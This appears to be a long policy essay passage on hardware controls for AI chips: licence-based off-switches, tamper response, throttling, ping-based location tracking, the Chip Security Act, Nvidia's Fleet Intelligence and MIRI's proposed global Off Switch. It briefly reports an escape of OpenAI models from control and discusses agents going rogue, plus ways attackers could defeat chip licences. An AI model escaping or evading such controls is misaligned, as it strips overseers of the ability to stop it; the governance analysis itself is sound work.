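A full shutdown has one advantage as a protection against misuse, because it forces customers to find out whether they can manage without AI. A hospital that has practised working without a model is harder to blackmail with the threat of losing it. But a five-minute shutdown is too short to show this properly. NEPIC's article gives the example of an accountancy firm that uses an AI agent to take on new clients and could tolerate losing it for a few days, but not for weeks or months.

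Drills protect people best when staff practise refusing a forged order, questioning an overly broad one, and restoring essential services. The British amendment required exercises only to ensure that operators could safely receive and carry out a direction. "Safely" might have covered checking for forgeries, but the amendment did not require anyone to practise questioning broad orders or restoring services. Staff who rehearse only how to shut systems down will do it faster whether or not the minister has a good reason. Holding drills on fixed dates would add another risk, because an attacker could send a real shutdown order on a day when everyone expected a drill.

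## Off-switches built into AI chips

An off-switch built into AI chips would work in any country, because buyers would install it along with the chips. By contrast, a British minister with the power to close data centres could close one in London, but not one in Texas or Shenzhen. If the chips needed a licence to keep working, even a hospital running a downloaded model on its own machines would depend on whoever issued the licences.

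The idea took its current form in early 2024. In January, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that each data-centre AI chip should stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its operating licence. In February, researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere proposed something similar. A passage quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Propose AI Apocalypse Kill Switches* describes a small processor on the chip that would hold a signed certificate. If the regulator did not renew the certificate before it expired, the chip would stop or slow down.

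### How the embedded off-switch works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed circuit design. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would do one simple job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data, but only while it had permission. For example, a block might read the first digit of an address and send the data left if the digit is 0 and right if it is 1. If that block stopped, the data would not arrive and the chip's results would be wrong.

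A block would renew its permission in five steps:

1. The block generates a random number 128 binary digits long.
2. The chip collects these numbers from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the licence issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs each number with a secret key. The signature is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot create one, so the chip holds no secret worth stealing.
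5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.

The allowance falls by one with each operation the block performs, and at zero the block stops without needing a command. Petrie chose this approach because an owner can keep a chip offline and shield it from radio signals, so a stop command might never arrive. Engineers call this design a deadman's switch, after the handle in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

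The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 3.65 trillion licences. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible numbers, so the chance that a new one matches any of the old ones is roughly 1 in 10^26. (Petrie's total is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but the risk is negligible either way.)

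Petrie wants thousands of blocks on each chip because an attacker usually needs to find only one flaw. With that many blocks, the attacker would have to get past most of them without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

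The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on, so the owner loses any remaining permission when the chip restarts.

### Firmware licences, and chips that destroy themselves

An earlier, simpler version, called offline licensing, would use the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. In Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. His example permits 10^15 cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The firmware checks the signature and accepts a licence only if its serial number is higher than the last one used. When the cycles run out, the chip halts until it has another licence.

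Firmware's main advantage is that it can reach chips people already own. Petrie estimated in 2024 that an update could do this within a year, and judging by Nvidia's public documents, the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. The main weakness is that the checks happen in one place, so someone with the right equipment and physical access to the chip has far less to defeat than in the embedded design. An owner could also keep several unused licences in reserve. The embedded design does not seem to allow this, because each licence is tied to a random number that a block has just generated.

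A separate mechanism, *tamper response*, reacts to a break-in rather than a missing licence. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can check how people use the chip. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes its secret keys. Its makers could also design it to blow many microscopic fuses, which would permanently ruin the chip. An expired licence does no permanent damage, because a new licence restarts the chip.

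A remote command to destroy chips would do much more harm as a weapon than refusing a licence. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep the tamper response separate from the second processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A faulty sensor or an angry technician could still trigger it and ruin expensive hardware.

The enclosure is also hard to build. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that AI chips need heavy cooling and very fast connections, both of which have to pass through the seal. A seal that only shows whether it has been opened would be easier to build. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that such a seal probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. This kind of seal cannot destroy a chip by mistake, but someone has to inspect it in person.

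### What exists so far

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware and classed embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

Some of the technology needed for an off-switch is already on sale. High-end AI chips check that their manufacturer has signed their firmware, and Intel has sold Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features by licence. Petrie thought his firmware licence would probably be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

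CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure licensing. Ansari adds four years for the new chips to become widespread. If the work began at the end of 2026, the switch would not cover most AI computing until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, anyone who wanted to avoid the switch could use older chips.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), by Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues, describes a gentler control that slows a chip instead of shutting it off. The researchers simulated an Nvidia A100 chip and restricted its access to its own fast memory. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. Some restrictions mostly slowed how fast a model reads a prompt, and others mostly slowed how fast it writes the answer. The simulated chip settled at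 its new speed within about 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

Slowing a chip does less collateral damage than stopping it, because work unrelated to AI can continue. Ma and Forzani object to a full shutdown partly for this reason. But a slowdown would be easier to use in secret. In Ma and Forzani's design, software cannot see or change the controls, so that an AI system cannot interfere with them. A customer whose chips became 20% slower might therefore spend months looking for a fault in its own programs.

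Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, reports that Nvidia's Sentry platform monitors AI agents as they work and can quarantine one within milliseconds of it crossing a security boundary. This is far more precise than a chip licence, which stops everything on the chip, but it requires monitoring what the agents do.

### Who could defeat it

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A company that wants to avoid the rules would mostly look for software mistakes, which existing security features can largely prevent. A well-funded criminal group could physically attack selected chips. A government could do the same with better laboratories, but altering thousands of chips individually would still be impractical. The more serious danger is that a government could plant a flaw in the design or at the factory, giving every chip the same weakness.

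Given these limits, Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A group that unlocked a few dozen could not train a frontier model with them.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block once designers add protection against known physical attacks. That may be right, but even if each block had to be five times larger, 10,000 of them would take up only 2.5% of an H100's transistors. A mistake in the blocks would be a bigger problem, because it could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. Petrie proposes reducing this risk with the tests chipmakers already use for other circuits. He also suggests mixing several types of block, so that breaking one kind of cryptography would not unlock the whole chip.

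### What happens when the issuer refuses to renew

If an issuer stops renewing the licences for a country's chips, the chips shut off as their licences expire. If the chips are in constant use and their renewals were spread evenly over time, the share that are off equals the number of days since renewals stopped divided by the length of a licence in days, until all are off.

| Licence length | Chips off after 1 day | After 10 days | After 30 days |
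|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 days | 3,333 | 33,333 | 100,000 |
| 90 days | 1,111 | 11,111 | 33,333 |
| 1 year | 274 | 2,740 | 8,219 |

Ten days after renewals stop, a third of the country's chips would be off under 30-day licences, but less than 3% under one-year licences. One-year licences would give the country time to negotiate, go to court or look for other chips, while one-day licences would force it to give in almost at once or lose all its AI computing.

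The same speed makes the switch useful in an emergency. If an issuer had refused all renewals from the start of the OpenAI models' four-day escape in July, only 13% of chips with 30-day licences would have stopped by the end. With one-day licences, all the chips would have stopped, along with everything else running on them. Mark Nitzberg's suggestion of a message every minute would be faster still, but a brief network fault could then stop a data centre.

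Long licences are therefore a poor way to stop an escaped agent, but they could still stop a slower danger, such as a training run that lasts for months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) refers to this use when it describes licensing as a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies.

Petrie's calculations assume one or two licences a day, although he also suggests making each licence last several days so engineers have time to repair a broken connection. His embedded design would therefore give the issuer almost immediate control.

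The table understates the damage in two ways. First, many AI servers contain eight chips that work closely together. If the chips had 30-day licences that expired on unrelated dates, only about 4% of servers would still have all eight running after ten days. An owner could avoid this by renewing each server's chips together. The second problem is harder to deal with. In the embedded design, a chip that loses power also loses its allowance, so a blackout during a dispute, whether accidental or caused by an attacker, could stop every affected chip at once, even those with 11 months left on their licences.

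An issuer could also refuse a single customer, because each licence applies to a particular chip. It could do this without giving an order or announcing anything, by leaving a request unanswered or blaming a backlog. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes stopping chips moved to a prohibited country, chips that fall under new export controls, and chips linked to "a disallowed actor". A government could decide that an opposition party or a newspaper that criticises it was a disallowed actor.

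An off-switch could be limited to slowing chips down. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip whose licence had expired would run at 1% of its normal performance. That might save some data, but 100,000 slowed chips would do the work of only 1,000 normal ones, too little to keep many hospitals running.

Petrie and colleagues propose a better safeguard, which they compare to a bill of rights. Some computing would always be available without a licence, such as using small groups of chips or running particular models that the authorities had approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model throughout a dispute. The drawback is that nobody could reliably withdraw this permission if an approved model later turned out to be dangerous. The chips in their proposal might also stop working unless they installed a firmware update every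 three months, which would give whoever signed the updates a second way to shut the chips off.

A reserve of spare licences is probably the cheapest protection for a buyer that fears coercion. But Petrie treats stockpiling as a weakness in his firmware design and suggests that regulators demand proof that an owner has used its old licences before issuing more. A six-month reserve that protects a hospital would also let a dangerous AI project run for another six months after regulators stopped issuing licences.

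### If someone steals or destroys the signing key

HotHardware warns that switches in chips would attract hackers. In this design, a hacker who stole the issuer's signing key could produce valid licences that keep chips running, which would disable the off-switch rather than the chips. This would be dangerous in an emergency, especially if the hacker was running the AI system that others wanted to stop.

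The damage could also be permanent in the embedded design, because the public key is part of the chip's wiring and the issuer could not replace it after a theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects only one batch. A firmware licence is easier to repair, because an update can contain a new key. However, anyone who stole the manufacturer's key for signing firmware could pass off altered firmware as genuine, and that firmware might ignore licences or stop the chips.

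Losing the key would be worse for owners. If an attacker destroyed every copy, nobody could issue new licences, and the chips would stop permanently as their existing ones ran out. With one-day licences, a million chips would stop within about a day. If each had cost $30,000, their owners would lose $30 billion of hardware.

Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the signing key in several places, although each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal it. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, so that one stolen key is not enough. But if all of them have to agree, any one of them can block a renewal.

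An attacker might not need the key, because cutting the connection between a data centre and the licence issuer has the same effect as refusing a licence. Petrie's precautions include longer licences and sending the licensing data by satellite or on a storage device.

### What the issuer can learn about a chip's owner

Refusing to renew a chip's licence can stop the chip without requiring any knowledge of what it is doing. CNAS argues that such controls need neither secret monitoring nor back doors. Supporters can, in principle, go further and say that a switch that receives no commands and sends no data reveals nothing about its user.

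Petrie's firmware licence comes close to this ideal. The owner reads the ID of each chip, sends the list to the regulator, by email if necessary, and loads the licence files the regulator sends back. This works even in a data centre with no outside connection.

The embedded design fits the description less well, because random numbers have to leave the chip at every renewal. Petrie puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes per chip and accepts that this may worry the operators of isolated data centres. With daily renewals, 100,000 chips would send out about a gigabyte a day. Encrypted data looks like random numbers, so an owner inspecting the numbers could not tell whether a dishonest manufacturer had hidden data in them. Petrie describes an alternative in which each block combines its own ID with a counter. The owner could predict those numbers and would notice if the chip sent anything else.

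Buyers would still have to trust the rest of the chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ways of checking that a finished chip matches its design and found that no single technique gives enough protection. Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of chips and photographing their circuits, which a large country could do but a hospital could not.

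The licensing process may reveal more about a chip's owner and use than the hardware does. Petrie's firmware design allows the regulator to ask who owns a chip, where it is and what it is for. A licence measured in clock cycles or operations also shows how busy a chip is, because a busy chip needs a new licence sooner. A regulator could avoid learning this by sending licences on a fixed schedule, but then owners would stockpile spare licences, which Petrie wants to prevent.

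Petrie also suggests two extensions to the switch. Licences could permit only particular models or approved tasks, and the blocks could keep a tamper-resistant record of the computations they allowed. Narrower licences would let an issuer stop one dangerous model without disabling the chip, but they would also let a government ban a model that answered questions about a massacre. Anyone who obtained the records could find out who had been running that model.

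### Would other countries accept it?

Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because giving one authority this power would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable". The comparison with nuclear inspections, which supporters of AI treaties often make, counts against an off-switch because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with its member states' consent but cannot turn off their reactors remotely.

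A chip licence would go further than the June order that alarmed European politicians, because it could also stop European and open-weight models from running on European machines.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) replies that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", and says that such a capability would be undesirable. It expects licences to be predictable for the user, and suggests that governments and companies could have to agree before one was issued. Petrie and colleagues, however, call a licence required for general use "effectively a remote off-switch". Whether licensing amounts to an off-switch depends mostly on the rules. CNAS has a good case if licences last a year and the issuer has a legal duty to renew them, but not if they last a day and the issuer can refuse without giving a reason.

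This objection applies even if the privacy argument is right. A government could threaten to turn off a foreign data centre without knowing what it was computing, as long as it knew which chips were there, and it would usually know that from the licence applications.

Countries might accept the switch anyway for its benefits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that a licence makes a stolen or smuggled chip much less useful, as Activation Lock does for a stolen iPhone. Access to better chips is a stronger incentive. CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions, and Petrie notes that this could help manufacturers keep customers they would otherwise lose. A country that must choose between licensed chips and no advanced chips might well take the licensed ones, even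 if it is unhappy about who holds the key.

Poorer countries might also receive a subsidy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle than technology, and suggests that development banks and other funds could help pay for the first chips with built-in controls. It proposes starting with public services such as national health systems, schools and advice for farmers, where adoption would be least difficult politically. But these services would also find it hardest to replace their chips if the issuer later refused to renew the licences.

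## Tracking AI chips, and Nvidia's dispute with China over back doors

Location verification is a technical check that tells someone outside the owner's company where a chip is. It cannot stop the chip by itself, whereas a licence issuer can stop a chip without knowing its location. The US government is interested in location verification because smugglers keep getting around its export controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

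### How signal delay shows where a chip is

Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a CSET study that compared five ways to track AI chips: visits by inspectors, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. The researchers judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and one form of geolocation, *ping-based location verification*, met all four criteria; GPS failed on security.

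In a typical ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its stored secret key and sends back the result. The signature shows which chip replied, and the server measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be no further away than

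maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore or southern Malaysia, but not in mainland China. Even Hainan, an island off China's south coast, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. If a smuggler somehow replaced the fibre with a radio link running at the full speed of light, the limit would rise to 600 kilometres, still far short of Hainan. Cables bend and the chip takes time to sign its reply, so the true distance is usually well below the limit.

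A reply cannot travel faster than light, so a fast one proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves very little, because the owner or a congested network can delay it. If congestion made a chip in Singapore take 40 milliseconds to answer, that delay would not rule out Shanghai. Someone would have to check the chip's location in person, and Feldgoise recommends keeping inspectors for this sort of follow-up.

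The main technical weakness is the secret key stored on each chip. A smuggler who extracted it could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

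Ping-based checks are cheap. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspectors never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

### What a location check reveals about a chip's owner

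One reply to a ping shows that a particular chip was on at a particular time, within a few hundred kilometres of a server. It doesn't show which building the chip is in, or which model or data it is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory checks, is right that a ping would not let anyone see what a chip is computing.

To tell whether a chip is where it is supposed to be, the checker needs a list of owners and approved sites as well as the chip's location. As records accumulate, the list and the replies together would show roughly how much AI computing each company and country has, where it is, and when new chips come into use. A competitor would pay for that information, and a hostile government could use it to choose targets.

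*Usage monitoring* goes further, because it reveals something about what the chips are doing. Cloud providers' billing systems already record much of the data needed, including how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they use. Ansari reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model, using similar readings that included power use, network traffic, and how hard the processor cores and memory were working. Nobody has systematically tested this against customers who disguise their work.

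Nvidia's H100 chips also have built-in counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. A government with those figures could estimate how much training a company had done, but it would need the records of whoever runs the service to read a user's conversation with the model.

Usage monitoring can be fairly limited. In one scheme Ansari describes, a cloud provider would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total neared a legal threshold, without inspecting the customer's data or code.

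Opponents of tracking sometimes recommend more intrusive alternatives. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* urges Congress to drop location tracking and focus on who is buying advanced chips and "how they are being used", with more monitoring of cloud infrastructure. That may catch more smugglers, but the authorities would learn much more about honest customers than they would from checking a chip's location.

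### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The bill would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also told the government to explore location verification.

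The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Under the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. It could choose among several kinds, including pings and periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence.

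The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. CSET's findings make Foster's account believable.

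In mid-November 2026 members of Congress were negotiating over whether to add the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. By early December it had not become law.

Location data would make a selective shutdown much easier, although the Act is about finding chips and a ping cannot turn one off. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists *geofencing*, which limits what a chip can do outside a set boundary, among the main approaches to the problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that reliable location reports could allow chips found in prohibited countries to be deactivated, so that companies could keep selling to the countries in between. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster wanted rules to track chips and also to stop them from starting up if they lacked a proper export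 licence.

### China's questions and Nvidia's denial

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls, and about two weeks earlier it had announced that the US government would let it resume sales. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown functions.

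Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door, a hidden way for someone to get into or control a chip. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no such functions and should never have them. He argued that a secret control in hardware is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments can also find. He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He said features for finding or wiping a lost phone were different because they are optional software under the user's control.

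Reber's argument is strong against a hidden or compulsory off-switch but weaker against location verification, because answering a ping doesn't give the server control over the chip. Nvidia also had money at stake, since it wanted Chinese customers to trust the H20 and did not want Congress to impose new requirements on the company.

The Chinese government had its own interest in the dispute because it was trying to build up domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. Bloomberg reported in August that officials were urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and doubts about the chip's security gave them a respectable reason to do so. The security fears were still reasonable, since members of Congress had proposed both of the functions that the regulator asked about.

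The same month, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert. Agents had added the devices to the shipments, so the report did not contradict Nvidia's denial, which covered only the chips themselves. But it showed Chinese buyers that the US could track shipments even if a manufacturer's denial was true. Nvidia would also have had difficulty proving its denial, because finished chips are so hard to check.

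### The Clipper chip

Reber supported his case with the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in April 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators listen in. Each chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key in two and gave each half to a different agency, so neither could decrypt a call alone. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could collect both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the block to get the call's key, and then decrypt the conversation.

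Buying a Clipper phone was voluntary. The US government offered buyers stronger encryption than most people could then get, and it tried to create a market by ordering thousands of the phones itself. Civil liberties groups feared abuse, and foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose encryption keys the US government held.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around it. The chip at the other end of a call checked the block of data using a code with only 65,536 possible values. A caller could therefore generate random blocks until one passed, which would take about 40 minutes on average with the device Blaze tested. The call would be encrypted as usual, but the block would be useless to investigators. This meant a careful criminal could escape the surveillance while ordinary customers remained exposed to it. Few people bought the phones, and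 the project had ended by 1996.

Clipper gave the government access to the content of calls, so it is a better precedent for usage monitoring than for pings. It is also an imperfect guide to whether buyers will accept tracking, because buyers in the 1990s could use encryption software without a government key, while a company that needs many of the best AI chips has few alternatives to Nvidia.

### How optional software became compulsory

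In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers could choose to install. It shows operators how their chips are performing across several data centres, including power use, workload and errors. Nvidia said the software could read this data but not change how a chip worked, and promised to publish the code of the part that runs on customers' machines. It also repeated that its chips had no kill switches or tracking hardware. But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) noted that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in, because it sends data to an outside server.

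On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for *neoclouds* (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, writes that Congress was then about to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and the Commerce Department uses its records in audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses signal delay and telemetry to judge whether a chip is at an authorised site.

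Nvidia can fairly say it has kept its word about the hardware. The software is not secret, and nothing published about it suggests it can turn a chip off. But Reber had defended phone-finding features as optional and under the user's control, and Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these customers. The change took less than a year and did not need a vote in Congress. A Malaysian neocloud that objects has no American statute to challenge in court. It can only negotiate with its supplier, which can refuse to sell it more chips.

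### Why buyers install a reporting channel

Fleet Intelligence is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) and can help data centre operators find chips that are overheating, failing or sitting idle. A server with eight advanced chips can cost several hundred thousand dollars, so owners would also like to be able to locate stolen ones. AI developers have another reason to want security features in hardware, because encrypting the connections between chips can protect model weights from theft. The same feature could let an outsider check or limit how many chips work together.

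Monitoring chips also benefits sellers. Some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips and connected them to train AI, which breaches Nvidia's terms. Monitoring would help Nvidia stop this and sell those customers its more expensive data-centre chips.

These benefits can also weaken scrutiny. A parliament would debate a proposal for a national register of AI chips, but engineers would decide whether to adopt a free tool for spotting faulty fans. They will ask whether it slows the machines down, but are less likely to ask what a foreign government could learn from it in five years. The people whose work runs on the chips probably won't hear about the decision.

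Side benefits also give more people a reason to keep the reporting channel open, even if chip smuggling ended. In June 2026 three makers of location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act. They promised higher sales, faster export approvals and bigger contracts for the chip industry, and acknowledged that they would profit too, according to an NBC report relayed in Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). GeoComply had already co-published a paper urging Congress to pass the bill. Data-centre staff would also have a reason to keep the channel once they depended on the software to find broken chips.

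The third effect is to increase the amount of data collected. A location check needs only an occasional signed reply, while fleet management works best with a constant stream of readings on power, temperature and workload. Similar readings have let researchers recognise AI training, so adding fleet management can turn a system for finding chips into one that also shows roughly what they are doing. Some policy proposals would combine these functions deliberately. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests allowing more exports of chips with location checks, metering to detect forbidden uses, and a way to enforce the rules, though it calls for metering that avoids revealing sensitive data.

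### The case for voluntary monitoring

Voluntary adoption still has advantages over a legal mandate. Customers who can refuse the software can demand to see its code, insist on limits, or turn it off after a dispute. A seller that wants it installed has to satisfy them. The government also gets better leads on smuggling without forcing the same equipment on every hospital and university that buys a chip.

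Monitoring may also help buyers avoid broad export restrictions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, the Commerce Department must either restrict exports broadly or let smuggling continue. If a Malaysian company can show that its chips are still in Malaysia, the US government has less reason to cut off the whole country. For that company, reporting a location might be a small burden in return for a reliable supply.

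The same group argues that privacy fears are exaggerated, because chip companies already collect operating data that is "far more invasive" than a location. This is a good answer to objections about pings alone, but it is less reassuring about surveillance in general. A government that can already demand detailed operating data can use it more effectively once it also knows where each chip is and who owns it.

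*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* supports building such tools but warns that governments could use carelessly designed ones to increase surveillance, infringe citizens' privacy and suppress legitimate activity, and that companies could lose trade secrets. It calls for rules on who may see the information and how they may use it. No statute sets such rules specifically for Fleet Intelligence, so its customers depend mainly on their contracts, general privacy law and Nvidia's restraint.

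The argument that use of the tool is voluntary also depends on it staying voluntary. For neoclouds outside the United States, it stayed voluntary for less than a year. Earlier voluntary use probably made it easier to require the tool, because Nvidia already had a working version running on a large number of chips.

### Could the buyer have the benefit without the reporting?

If a buyer could get a side benefit without sending reports to an outsider or letting an outsider stop the chip, that benefit is a reason to install the part that provides it, but not the rest.

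| Benefit | Does it need outside reporting or shutdown? | A narrower design |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faulty or idle chips | No | Software that keeps its readings inside the data centre |
| Protecting model weights | No | Encryption with keys that the customer holds |
| Finding stolen chips | Yes, the chip has to contact someone | Reports that go only to the owner, who can share them with the police |
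| Making stolen chips useless | Yes, it needs a shutdown function | A lock that only the owner can trigger |
| Proving that exported chips have not moved | Yes, the proof is a report | Occasional pings that record only whether the chip is in a permitted area |

The narrower designs have drawbacks. An owner who smuggles chips will not report them stolen, so a channel that only the owner controls cannot help enforce export controls. A small company may also want Nvidia's engineers to see its readings, because they can diagnose a fault faster than its own staff.

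Neoclouds need to report only proof of location to Nvidia or the Commerce Department. Nvidia could get that proof by requiring signed replies to pings, and leave performance readings in the data centre unless the customer chose to share them. It would then lose the telemetry it now uses as a second check on location, so some smugglers might escape detection. Inspectors could make up for part of that loss by visiting sites whose replies were slow or missing.

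## An international system for halting AI development

Nvidia's tracking covers only its own chips, and only those held by some of its customers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wants governments to be able to find nearly every large group of AI chips in the world, whoever made or owns them, and to stop their owners from training dangerous models. MIRI calls this ability an *Off Switch*, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Using it would bring about a *Halt*, a global moratorium on frontier AI that could last for decades.

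Governments would build the Off Switch first and decide on a Halt later. MIRI believes that companies are on course to build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at every kind of thinking, before anyone knows how to control it, and that this would probably cause human extinction. Few governments share that view, so Barnett and Scher ask them only to keep the option of a Halt open. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off-switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

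This makes the proposal easier to support, but it doesn't postpone all the dangers. The registers, inspectors and legal powers would exist as soon as governments built the system, and a government could misuse them without declaring a Halt.

### What a Halt would require

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the tools governments might need and rates how ready the technology is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns much of that list into a draft treaty. The table draws on both papers.

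| Tool | What the enforcing body would learn | What it could stop | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where each large group of chips is, how many it contains and how they are connected | Sales and transfers of chips | High, for tracking shipments |
| Monitored data centres | What kind of work the chips do, from cameras, power readings and reruns of declared jobs | All AI work at a site that it cannot verify | High |
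| Limits on training | The code, data and planned size of each large training run | A new model, before or during training | High, for setting limits |
| Inspections | What is inside a suspected site | A hidden project | High |
| Research controls | Who works on what, and for whom | Funding, teaching and publishing banned research | Medium to high |
| Consumer hardware controls | Possibly who owns powerful home computers and what they run | Sales of these machines, or AI training on them | Low |

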